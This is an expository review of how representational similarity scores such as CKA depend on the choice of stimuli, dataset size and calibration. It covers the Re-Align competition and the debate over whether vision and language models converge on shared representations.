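In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) compared 64 vision networks on 23 image datasets. Thirty of the networks are supervised, meaning they learned to classify labelled photographs. Twenty are self-supervised, meaning they learned from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches. The other 14 learned to match images with their captions. Ten of the datasets contain everyday images from many domains, as ImageNet does, and six cover a single domain, such as flowers, cars or pets. Four contain specialised medical or aerial images. The last three, which Ciernik and colleagues call structured, include textures and facial expressions.

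On each dataset, the researchers computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of networks, using at most 10,000 images. They first scaled every response vector to the same length, which limits the influence of images that evoke unusually strong responses. The consistency between two datasets $A$ and $B$ is the Pearson correlation $\rho(s_A,s_B)$, where $s_A$ lists the CKA of every pair of networks on $A$ and $s_B$ lists the CKA of the same pairs on $B$.

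An invented example with three networks, $f$, $g$ and $h$, illustrates what this measure registers and what it ignores:

| Pair of networks | CKA on dataset A | CKA on dataset B | CKA on dataset C |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, g | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| f, h | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| g, h | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Every score is lower on B than on A, but the consistency of A and B is exactly 1 because each score on B is 0.1 plus half the score on A. Datasets A and C have almost the same average score, but their consistency is only 0.40 because $f$ is closest to $g$ on one dataset and to $h$ on the other.

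Over all 253 pairs of datasets, consistency averaged 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124). At that average, scores on one dataset account for 57% of the variance in scores on another. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that the ordering of network pairs is largely the same across datasets. If the scores followed a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.756, two randomly chosen pairs of networks would have the same order on both datasets 77% of the time. That probability would be 95% for two pairs whose scores differ by two standard deviations on one dataset, and 58% for two pairs whose scores differ by a quarter of a standard deviation.

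### Which networks and datasets are consistent

Pairs of self-supervised networks had the most consistent scores. Consistency was lowest when one network was supervised and the other had learned from captions. Architecture made little difference, and size made only slightly more. As a check, Ciernik and colleagues picked six reference networks, a convolutional network and a transformer for each of the three training objectives. Even the supervised and caption-trained reference networks had more consistent scores with self-supervised networks than with networks from their own group.

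High consistency does not mean high similarity. The caption-trained networks were the most alike on individual datasets, and the self-supervised ones were less so. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that supervised and caption-trained networks learn features tied to particular categories, which carry over poorly to datasets without those categories. A more mundane explanation they offer is that the self-supervised networks could be more consistent because they learned from very different tasks. This would matter because a correlation depends on how widely the scores spread. Suppose each dataset adds random deviations with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the scores. If the stable differences between pairs have a standard deviation of 0.15, the expected consistency is 0.90, but it falls to 0.50 if their standard deviation is only 0.05. A group of networks that are all alike can therefore look inconsistent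 even when its scores change no more between datasets than those of a varied group.

The choice of measure affects some of these comparisons. RSA based on Spearman correlation gave the same pattern across training objectives. With an RBF kernel of small bandwidth, which responds mainly to near neighbours, the objective still mattered most, but supervised pairs became more consistent than caption-trained pairs. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) clustered networks by similarity on ImageNet, Ecoset, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The supervised clusters stayed the same across these datasets while the self-supervised ones changed, which is closer to the opposite of the main result. The results needn't conflict, since a few shifts among close scores can rearrange a cluster while barely changing a correlation over many pairs.

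Datasets with many domains agreed best with one another. Three of these ten datasets regroup photographs from ImageNet, so some of the agreement probably comes from shared images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 agreed particularly well with each other, perhaps because both contain very small pictures, but less well with ImageNet. A dataset of aircraft and two medical ones, of retinas and of tissue samples, agreed with almost none of the others. A researcher who ranks networks by their similarity on ImageNet therefore has little reason to expect the same ranking on tissue samples.

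### Why mid-range scores vary most

For each pair of networks, Ciernik and colleagues also computed the mean and standard deviation of CKA across the datasets. The standard deviation was small for pairs with a very high or very low mean and largest for pairs with a mean in between. This is partly because CKA is limited to values between 0 and 1. Scores in that range with mean $m$ can't have a standard deviation above $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, which is 0.5 at a mean of 0.5 but only 0.22 at a mean of 0.95.

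The researchers tested whether the upper limit produced the pattern by transforming the scores with the arccosine and the tangent, which both stretch the top of the scale. The pattern became more pronounced. But neither transformation stretches the bottom of the scale, so the low variability of very dissimilar pairs may still be partly due to the limit at 0.

The linear formula suggests another reason why pairs with middling average scores tend to vary the most across datasets. If two systems weight the features identically, up to a rotation of their units, their CKA is 1 whatever the covariance of the stimuli. If they share only some features, as the shape-and-colour and shape-and-texture systems do, their score changes with the stimuli and tends to fall in the middle on average. The argument is weaker for pairs with low average scores, because two systems with no common feature can still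 score high if their features happen to occur together in the stimulus set.

### Similarity and differences in accuracy

The dataset also determines whether similar networks perform similarly. Ciernik and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each network's responses to each dataset and measured its accuracy. They then correlated the CKA of each pair of networks with the absolute difference in their accuracy. This correlation should be negative if similar networks perform similarly.

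The correlation was strongly negative on the structured datasets and on every single-domain dataset, such as flowers and pets, except a collection of house numbers. It was weak on the specialised datasets. It varied across the many-domain datasets, and ImageNet had the weakest negative correlation of all 23 datasets. Many pairs of networks had a low CKA on ImageNet even though both networks classified it accurately.

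Ciernik and colleagues attribute this to the number of cues a dataset offers. A network can recognise a boat by its hull or by the water around it, so there are several ways to succeed on ImageNet, but there are fewer ways to tell one flower from another. They add that many of the networks were trained on ImageNet and may have learned features that work only there. They did not measure how many cues each dataset offers. Still, whether better networks converge on a single representation evidently depends on the dataset.

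### Absolute scores and rankings

Brown, Shapiro and colleagues (2024), in *Wild Comparisons*, also tested how similarity scores change when the stimuli come from outside the networks' training distribution or cover only part of it, such as a single class. They used measures including CKA and Procrustes distance, which is the mismatch that remains after rotating one representation to fit another as closely as possible. The similarity of two given networks changed in both cases, but the relative order, such as whether network A is closer to B than C is, changed little "for reasonable datasets".

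The two studies agree that similarity scores don't carry over between datasets. A CKA of 0.7 on one dataset doesn't predict a CKA of 0.7 on the next. Ciernik and colleagues are describing these scores when they conclude that pairwise similarities rarely transfer from one dataset to another, while Brown and colleagues consider similarity measures robust enough to be promising for real-world networks. On rankings, the studies differ in degree. A correlation of 0.756 preserves most of the order, but under the normal assumption it still reverses nearly one comparison in four.

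The word "reasonable" probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. Ciernik and colleagues also found high consistency across varied datasets of everyday photographs, and it broke down mainly when one of the datasets was medical or otherwise unusual. They also compared many more networks, and a large pool contains many pairs with nearly equal scores, whose order is easy to reverse. Nearly equal scores may also explain why CKA seldom put neighbouring copies in the right order when Cui and colleagues compared noisy copies of one network on corrupted images. Klabunde and colleagues similarly summarise the evidence as showing that changing the input distribution significantly affects CKA and Procrustes scores, but that similarities inside and outside the training distribution correlate.

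If one pair of networks scores much higher in similarity than another pair on one collection of everyday photographs, it will therefore probably score higher on a different collection of everyday photographs too. A small difference may not hold, and a threshold such as "CKA above 0.8" has no fixed meaning across datasets.

### The Re-Align Challenge

Re-Align (2026), a workshop on representational alignment at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, ran a competition that made use of these dependencies. In the Blue Team task, entrants chose 20 vision networks from a fixed list so that their representations would be as similar as possible on a hidden set of images. In the Red Team task, they chose 1,000 images on which the networks' representations would be as different as possible. The images had to come from ImageNet's validation set or from ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects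 in unusual positions and settings. The workshop scored both tasks with CKA, but entrants could use any data and any measure when choosing. It received seven submissions, with 81 attempts at the Blue task and 90 at the Red, and accepted five reports after a light review.

One Blue Team entry, *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, reports the mean CKA of four sets of 20 networks on three image datasets. Imagenette is a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes.

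| Set of 20 networks | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette | Hidden images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed architectures, chosen for high CKA on Imagenette | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Attention-based, chosen using both collections | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Mainly convolutional, with blurring, chosen using CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Transformers only, chosen by hand | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The mixed set has the highest score of the four on Imagenette and the lowest on the hidden images. Selection exaggerates this reversal, because the entrants picked the mixed set for its Imagenette score, and a set chosen this way usually does worse on new images. But selection on Imagenette can't explain why the mixed set scores 0.16 higher than the transformers on CIFAR-100 and lower than them on the hidden images. The entrants suggest that convolutional networks and transformers agree on ten coarse classes but differ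 on finer distinctions. They also suspect that enlarging CIFAR-100's small images disturbs the transformers more. The table covers only four sets of networks, and the first two collections have only 500 images each, which is too little data to choose between these explanations.

### Variation between and within categories

*Dogs aren't Cars*, by the team that won both tasks, gives a more general account of what CKA measures. CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual stimuli, and agreement about categories dominates the score when the stimuli span many categories. Almost any competent classifier separates dogs from cars, so two networks may score high because both can do the task.

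To see how this works, split each system's centred representation into two parts, $X=M_X+W_X$. Each row of $M_X$ holds the mean response to that image's category, and each row of $W_X$ holds the image's deviation from that mean. The deviations in every category add up to zero, so the products of one system's category means with either system's deviations cancel. For two systems and the same images,

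$$Y^\top X=M_Y^\top M_X+W_Y^\top W_X$$

Suppose also that category means and deviations occupy separate directions in each response space, and that each part has the same size in both systems. Then CKA is a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{b^2\,c_B+w^2\,c_W}{b^2+w^2},\qquad b=\|M_X^\top M_X\|_F,\quad w=\|W_X^\top W_X\|_F$$

Here $c_B$ is the CKA of the category means and $c_W$ is the CKA of the deviations. If all images belong to one category, centring makes $M_X$ zero, so the score is $c_W$.

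The weights depend on how many directions carry the variance as well as on its total amount. In another invented case, half of the variance lies between categories and half within them, with the within-category half spread evenly over 100 directions. Let the networks agree well about categories ($c_B=0.9$) and poorly about individual images ($c_W=0.3$). A set of $k$ equally distinct categories of equal size has means that spread over $k-1$ directions:

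| Number of categories | Weight of the category part | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

The category part can determine almost the entire score when there are a few broad categories, but it would have little weight with a thousand equally distinct ones. Real categories are not equally distinct. ImageNet's thousand fall into large groups, such as animals and vehicles, which concentrate the variance in a few directions. The statement in *Dogs aren't Cars* about stimulus sets with many categories is therefore best read as applying to coarse groups. Read this way, it can be consistent with a result that would otherwise be hard to reconcile with it. Ciernik and colleagues found that supervised networks were highly similar on the pets dataset and much less similar on ImageNet. Pets are a single domain, but they divide into cats and dogs, and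 that division can dominate the score.

### The dog-breed result

The winners of the Red Team task applied this reasoning in *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*. They took 6,250 ImageNet photographs of 118 dog breeds and seven kinds of wild canid, and searched for the 1,000 with the lowest mean CKA, using 25 networks as stand-ins for the full list of about 141. The search started from images on which the networks differed most, added others one at a time, and then tried hundreds of thousands of swaps.

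Submissions were scored as 1 minus the mean CKA over all pairs. The chosen images scored 0.5544, a mean CKA of about 0.45, while the lowest-ranked attempt on the leaderboard, in 72nd place, scored 0.393, a mean CKA of about 0.61. The mean CKA on the stand-ins was 0.44, close to the actual result. For an earlier version with 11 stand-ins that all took images of the same resolution, the predicted mean CKA was 0.42 and the actual value was 0.45.

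These figures show that competent networks agree only moderately on some sets of ImageNet photographs, but not how much of the drop comes from restricting the images to dogs. The winners report no score for 1,000 dogs picked at random, or for the same search over all categories, and the next competitor reached 0.5499. *Dogs aren't Cars* also overstates the effect of the restriction when it says that a set of dogs removes "the categorical signal entirely". The restriction removes the coarse division between dogs and everything else, but differences between breed means remain in the stimuli, because each breed is an ImageNet category that the networks trained on ImageNet learned to recognise.

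According to the winning entry, the remaining disagreement reflects architecture, with convolutional networks grouping dogs by texture and background and transformers grouping them by pose and outline. That interpretation comes from earlier research, and the entry does not test it on these images. The entry also recommends using stimuli from a single category to measure real alignment. Like the correction for input similarity, this risks discarding something the networks share, since telling dogs from cars is part of what they compute. Computing separate scores for category means and for deviations from those means would retain both kinds of agreement.

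The winning team's Blue Team result suggests that the score may also depend on network capacity. In *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, the team expected transformers to be the most alike, but its search over the whole list selected small convolutional and mobile networks, which scored 0.76 on the hidden images. The team proposes that networks with little capacity cannot develop distinctive representations and end up with those the task requires, but no experiment varied capacity while holding the rest fixed. The team also calls the margin over transformers wide, but measured it only on its own test images, where the transformer set scored between 0.39 and 0.49. The other entry's transformer set scored 0.70 on the hidden images, a much smaller gap, though the two sets may contain different networks.

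### Scores for individual images

A single score for a whole dataset conceals which stimuli the networks represent alike. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, proposed a score for each stimulus. With $K_i$ and $L_i$ as the rows for stimulus $i$ in the two systems' centred similarity matrices, the score is the cosine between them:

$$p_i=\frac{K_i\cdot L_i}{\|K_i\|\,\|L_i\|}$$

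It is high when the stimulus stands in the same relation to all the other stimuli in both systems. Kolling and colleagues found that a high score also goes with a large overlap in nearest neighbours, and that the plain average of the scores behaves much like CKA. The exact relation follows from the kernel form of linear CKA:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sum_i \frac{\|K_i\|\,\|L_i\|}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}\;p_i$$

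CKA gives more weight to stimuli whose matrix rows are long, which are usually those with responses far from the mean. In the four-picture example, all rows within each matrix have the same length, and each picture scores 0.87, which is also the CKA score.

Kolling and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from different random weights and compared them on the 10,000 test images. CKA between such copies is above 0.9, but on average 710 images scored below 0.85. The copies disagreed most often about the class of these images and usually misclassified them. To see whether unfamiliarity lowers the score, the researchers then altered 10% of the test images in various ways, including adversarial changes, which are small changes computed to mislead a network. The altered images scored lower than the untouched ones for every kind of alteration.

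*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) extends the pattern from pairs of copies to large pools of vision and language models. The models represented an image more consistently if it was typical of its category, and if they agreed in their decisions about it. The ranking of stimuli by consistency was similar across pools, including pools of different architectures and sizes. A dataset with many typical images should therefore tend to produce higher scores than one with many atypical images, even if both cover the same categories.

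Scores for individual images must account for rotation, just as scores for datasets must. Another Red Team entry, *Maximally Disagreeing Images*, searched ImageNet's validation photographs without restricting the category. It reduced each network's responses to 16, 32 or 64 principal components and compared an image's coordinates directly across networks. But the third component of one network need not correspond to the third component of another, and the sign of each component is arbitrary. Two networks with identical geometry could therefore seem to disagree about every image. The image rankings from the three settings hardly correlated, with a highest correlation of about 0.15. The entrants took this as a sign that each setting captures different information, but mismatched coordinates could produce the same result. Kolling and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing relations among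 stimuli.

### Text sets for language models

Fewer studies have varied the stimuli for language models. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) computed CKA for 276 pairs of models on four sets of text: general prose from WikiText, mathematics problems from GSM8K and from MATH, and questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Each set had 817 to 1,319 texts.

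On WikiText, scores ranged from 0.106 to 0.92. The lowest score was between two sizes of Gemma 3, although models from the same family generally scored higher with each other than with models from other families. Scores on WikiText and GSM8K agreed less than scores on other combinations of text sets, so the similarity rankings of language models can also change with the stimuli. The school mathematics problems in GSM8K resemble one another in form far more than passages of general prose do, which may contribute to the lower agreement, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that property.

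### Causes that the comparisons cannot separate

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 differ in resolution, number of categories, and how much background surrounds each object, so any of these could explain why scores on the two disagree. Shrinking the ImageNet photographs to the size of CIFAR-10's and repeating the comparison would test the effect of resolution alone. Kolling and colleagues similarly altered some images while keeping the networks the same, so their result supports a causal claim about the alterations, though not about unfamiliar images in general.

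The pretrained networks that Ciernik and colleagues used also differed in both training method and training data. Only caption-trained networks were trained on the very largest image collections, and no caption-trained network was trained on ImageNet or on ImageNet-21k, an extended version with about 21,000 categories. The effect of training on captions therefore can't be separated from the effect of the training images. Every network trained on ImageNet-21k was supervised. Supervised and self-supervised networks are still easier to compare, because the pool includes both kinds trained on the standard ImageNet.

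The researchers ran a more controlled comparison to test the effect of training data content. They used four convolutional architectures, each with one version trained on ImageNet and another on Places365, a collection of scenes. The versions trained on scenes had more consistent similarities across the 23 datasets. Architecture and objective were the same in both groups, so the training data is the likely cause, but four networks yield only six pairs per group. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that a narrower domain allows fewer solutions. But Places365 differs from ImageNet in more than breadth, so testing that idea would require training the same architectures on narrower and broader subsets of a single collection.

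## The effect of the number of stimuli

The number of stimuli alone can change a similarity score. Plain CKA is too high when there are few stimuli and the systems have many units, even if the systems have nothing in common. Scores that count shared nearest neighbours depend on sample size in a different way, and this dependence became central to a 2026 dispute over whether capable AI models converge on one representation.

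### Why unrelated systems can score close to 1

Suppose the responses of two systems are independent random noise. Within each system, the inner product of a stimulus's response vector with itself is a sum of squares, so it grows in proportion to the number of units, $m$. The inner product of the response vectors for two different stimuli is a sum of positive and negative terms that mostly cancel, so its typical size grows only as $\sqrt m$. With enough units, the diagonal dominates both similarity matrices, and each approximates a multiple of the identity matrix. CKA is the cosine between the two centred matrices, so it approaches 1.

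The number of units this takes depends on the number of stimuli, $n$. A similarity matrix has $n$ diagonal entries and $n(n-1)$ others, so the diagonal dominates only when $m$ is much larger than $n$. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation from earlier work on the RV coefficient. For unrelated systems with $m_1$ and $m_2$ units, it amounts to

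$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\sqrt{\frac{m_1}{m_1+n+1}\cdot\frac{m_2}{m_2+n+1}}$$

With 1,000 stimuli, two unrelated systems score about 0.09 if each has 100 units, 0.50 if each has 1,000, and 0.91 if each has 10,000.

When units far outnumber stimuli, random responses place every stimulus about equally far from every other. Two systems with random responses therefore have nearly the same geometry on the stimuli tested, so their high score is accurate for those stimuli. It is misleading as an estimate for a wider population of stimuli, because it would fall towards 0 if the researcher kept adding stimuli.

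Real responses are not pure noise, so researchers measure the inflation with a null baseline, the score that remains after they shuffle which stimulus in one system goes with which in the other. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact mean of linear CKA over all possible shuffles:

$$\frac{\sqrt{P_X P_Y}}{n-1}$$

Here $P_X$ and $P_Y$ are the participation ratios of the two systems' responses. In the four-picture example these are 1.47 and 1.8, so the baseline is 0.54. The correct pairing has a CKA of 0.87, and a third of the 24 possible pairings score at least that high. Four pictures therefore give almost no evidence that systems A and B are related.

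### How debiased CKA removes the inflation

For a whole population of stimuli, CKA depends on the similarities between pairs of independently drawn stimuli. The plain formula also pairs each stimulus with itself, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Limited Inputs and Features*. The contribution of these self-pairs shrinks as $1/n$, but it can be large in a small sample. Debiased CKA replaces each HSIC in the formula with an estimator that Song and colleagues developed, which never uses one stimulus twice in the same term:

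$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

$\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the uncentred kernel matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and the last two terms replace centring. Kornblith and colleagues added this version in an update to their 2019 paper. This version's score ranges from −1 to 1, and its mean over all shuffles is exactly 0. For the four pictures it is 0.72, the same as the Pearson RSA score, because both leave out the diagonal.

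Debiasing removes the average error but not the random variation around it. Shi and colleagues also show that the standard deviation of debiased CKA over all shuffles is $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$, which is 0.71 for four stimuli, 0.08 for 20 and 0.001 for 1,024. The debiased score of 0.72 for four stimuli is therefore only about one standard deviation above chance.

### Shuffled brain recordings

Brain studies often have far more measurements per stimulus than stimuli. Murphy and colleagues first tested the effect on random numbers. They compared a matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices that had from 10 to 250,000 columns. Plain CKA rose steadily with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. (The approximation puts the limit of plain CKA in this test at about 0.71, since it reaches 1 only when both matrices have many more columns than rows.)

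They then used THINGS, a public collection of brain responses to photographs of objects. From it they took fMRI responses to 720 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure magnetic fields outside the head, for 1,854 images. Three people contributed data of each kind. The researchers compared fMRI responses from the primary visual cortex, and MEG recordings from sensors at the back of the head, with the layers of two image-recognition networks. They made these comparisons with images and brain responses correctly paired, with the brain responses shuffled, and with random numbers in place of the brain data.

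Plain CKA was high even for the random numbers. For the real recordings, it increased from layer to layer whether or not the pairing was correct. The correct pairing scored slightly higher than the shuffled one for fMRI, but no higher for MEG. Debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly paired fMRI data, but showed no similarity for MEG. Without the shuffled control, a researcher could have read the increase in plain CKA as evidence that the later layers resemble the brain more closely.

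Murphy and colleagues suggest that plain CKA is sensitive to both the general structure of neural data and the stimuli. The formula for the shuffled mean quantifies the effect of general structure, because it contains only the participation ratios and the number of stimuli. The brain data and images stayed the same across layers, so the rise in the shuffled scores must come from higher participation ratios in the later layers. The MEG result is weaker evidence about the brain, since noisy recordings can also reduce debiased CKA to zero.

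### Recording only some of the units

Debiased CKA corrects for having few stimuli, but an electrode array also records only a few of the neurons in an area. Chun and colleagues show that this introduces an error in the opposite direction. If a researcher samples $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ neurons from two populations with participation ratios $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$, the expected debiased CKA is approximately the true value multiplied by

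$$\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}\cdot\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}}$$

The error comes from the denominator of CKA, which compares each population with itself. This comparison pairs each neuron with itself, just as the diagonal of a similarity matrix pairs each stimulus with itself. The numerator has no such error if the two populations have separate neurons. In a simulation with 200 neurons per population, 300 dimensions and a true CKA of 1, the formula gives 0.40, and showing more stimuli would not reduce the error.

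Their estimator leaves out repeated neurons as well as repeated stimuli, and in the simulation it recovered values close to 1 even from small samples. It needs the responses of individual neurons, so a similarity matrix, which sums over neurons, is not enough. A small bias remains because CKA is a ratio of estimates. In an artificial network, a researcher can usually record every unit in a layer, so no correction for sampling units is needed unless the layer is treated as a sample from a larger population.

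### Generalising to new stimuli

An unbiased score can still vary a great deal from one sample of stimuli to the next. Researchers need to know how large this variation is before they can claim that model A resembles a brain area more than model B does on untested stimuli. They could measure it directly by repeating the experiment many times with new stimuli. Schütt and colleagues instead estimate it for RSA with a bootstrap. They draw stimuli at random, with replacement, from those in the experiment to form many sets of the original size, then compute the variance of the RSA scores across these sets.

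Each stimulus affects $n-1$ entries of the dissimilarity matrix, so the entries are not independent. Resampling whole stimuli preserves this dependence, whereas an ordinary standard error over the entries would ignore it. Some stimuli appear more than once in a resampled set. The distance between a stimulus and its copy is zero in every system, so the researchers exclude those entries.

To generalize to both new people and new stimuli, researchers must resample both. Schütt and colleagues found that simply resampling both together counts measurement noise three times. Suppose that differences between people contribute a variance of 2, differences between stimuli contribute 3, and noise contributes 1, so the true variance is 6. Resampling only people gives 2 + 1 = 3, and resampling only stimuli gives 3 + 1 = 4. Resampling both gives 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. The corrected estimate doubles the sum of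 the two single estimates and then subtracts the joint one, which gives 2 × (3 + 4) − 8 = 6. Without the correction, the error bars are too wide, and researchers may miss real differences between models.

The researchers tested the method on simulated data from neural networks, where they knew which model had produced the data, and on recordings from mice and people. For the recordings, they checked whether conclusions from part of a dataset held in the whole, which is a fair test of generalisation within one collection of stimuli. The method treats the stimuli as a random sample from the population of interest, but experimenters often choose them by hand. Grouped stimuli also supply less independent evidence. For example, 12 photographs of each of 60 objects supply less than 720 unrelated photographs, so resampling single photographs would understate the uncertainty about new objects.

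### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some networks learned from images and others from text. The main evidence came from giving 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The more capable language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models.

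The comparison used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each stimulus, one finds the $k$ most similar other stimuli in each system and calculates the share that the two lists have in common. The score is the average over all stimuli:

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i}\left|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)\right|$$

$N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of stimulus $i$ in system $X$. With $n$ stimuli, two unrelated systems have an average overlap of $k/(n-1)$, regardless of how many units they have. In the four-picture example, each picture's nearest neighbour is its partner in both systems, as the dog is for the cat, so the overlap is 1 for $k=1$. For $k=2$ it is 0.5, because the cat's next neighbour is the car in system A and the truck in system B. Therefore, $k$ determines how small a difference between systems the overlap can detect.

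### From 1,024 pairs to millions

Huh and colleagues set $k$ to 10, about 1% of their 1,024 pairs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that a collection of this size tests only coarse agreement. It may contain only ten other vehicles, for example, so the ten closest matches to a photograph of a car are the same in both models. In a larger collection, the closest matches may be cars in the same pose for a vision model and captions about the same make of car for a language model.

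Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and enlarged the collection searched for neighbours, first to a million pairs from the same Wikipedia dataset and then to 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap at $k=10$ fell from 0.135 on the original set to 0.008 on 15 million pairs. Comparisons between two vision models or between two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. An overlap of 0.008 is thousands of times the chance level for a collection that large, but Koepke and colleagues argue that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. They also found that most of the remaining single-neighbour matches were near-duplicates that their filtering had missed.

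With a million pairs and $k=10$, it was also no longer true that more capable language models resembled DINOv2 more closely. When the researchers raised $k$ to 1% of the collection, or 10,000 neighbours, the scores returned to about their original level and the trend with capability reappeared. The original finding therefore still holds for broad distinctions, such as the one between vehicles and buildings.

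Shi and colleagues measured the same effect on collections of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. At $k=10$, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. It fell more slowly for pairs of vision models, and hardly at all for copies of one language model trained from different random weights. At a fixed ratio of $k$ to $n$, the scores for $k=10$ and $k=100$ differed by at most 4%. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the finer scale of comparison. This explanation is compatible with the measurements by Koepke and colleagues, who also describe a fixed $k$ as an increasingly fine test as the collection grows. But Koepke and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the two kinds of model organise detail differently.

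### Newer models and better captions

Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test on 1,024 pairs with 55 language models, including recent ones. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the recent models' similarity to DINOv2 levelled off instead of continuing the earlier trend. On two measures of basic language prediction and common sense, the trend partly continued.

The captions may explain some of this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3, again with 1,024 pairs and $k=10$. The correlation between overlap and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 on the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on DOCCI, a set of photographs with detailed, human-written descriptions. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the DOCCI descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length does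 not explain the difference. The paper attributes the higher correlation on DOCCI to clean, informative captions, although DOCCI also contains different photographs. Overlap did not correlate significantly with accuracy on GSM8K, so the trend depends on which ability one measures.

Better captions restore a trend in coarse agreement, but they don't close the gap at finer levels. Koepke and colleagues used a language model to help write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words and remained well below the agreement between two vision models. Pairing each picture with only one caption also tends to raise scores. When the researchers added several captions per picture or several pictures per caption, the overlap fell, even though they counted any caption or picture from the right source as a match.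 They regard that fall as a limitation of the measure, since the models hadn't changed.

### Convergence after a shuffled baseline

Large models have wider layers and more of them, and both raise plain CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that the original comparison had up to eight times as many units as stimuli. The original comparison also reported the highest score over all pairs of layers, one from each model. The maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical chance score, so deeper models tend to score higher even if they are unrelated.

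To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffle the pairing of pictures and captions many times, applying each shuffle to all layers at once, and record the maximum each time. They take roughly the 95th percentile of these maxima as a threshold $\tau$ and convert the observed maximum $s$ to

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1. Unlike debiasing, the procedure works for any similarity measure.

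Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the original 1,024 stimuli. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. An RBF version of CKA with a small bandwidth, which compares the distances between near neighbours, showed no alignment after calibration. They concluded that models converge on which stimuli are neighbours but not on global geometry, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. With $k=10$ and 1,024 stimuli, however, "local" still means the nearest 1%, which Koepke and colleagues regard as coarse. The calibration is also valid only if all shuffles are equally likely when the models are unrelated, so grouped stimuli would need shuffles that preserve the groups.

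The evidence against global convergence is less secure than the drop in correlation suggests. Suppose that a small language model has a raw CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, while a larger one has a raw CKA of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.65. Their calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.14, so the order reverses. Shi and colleagues show that this can happen because the threshold follows the layers with the highest participation ratios, which need not be the layers that produce the best match. They measured the rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models:

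| Family | Maximum over layers, raw | Maximum over layers, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

For debiased CKA, whose baseline is 0 at every layer, calibration changed these correlations by 0.06 or less. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the trend in calibrated plain CKA also kept its direction in all four families. But the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results are each based on three model sizes, and preparing the responses differently reversed the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

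### Neighbours, distances and their order

CKA is a global measure that depends on the sizes of distances, while nearest-neighbour overlap is a local measure that depends only on which stimuli are closest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a global measure that ignores the sizes of distances. This measure takes each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the stimuli, and counts the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, the overlap between trees increased with model size much as nearest-neighbour overlap did.

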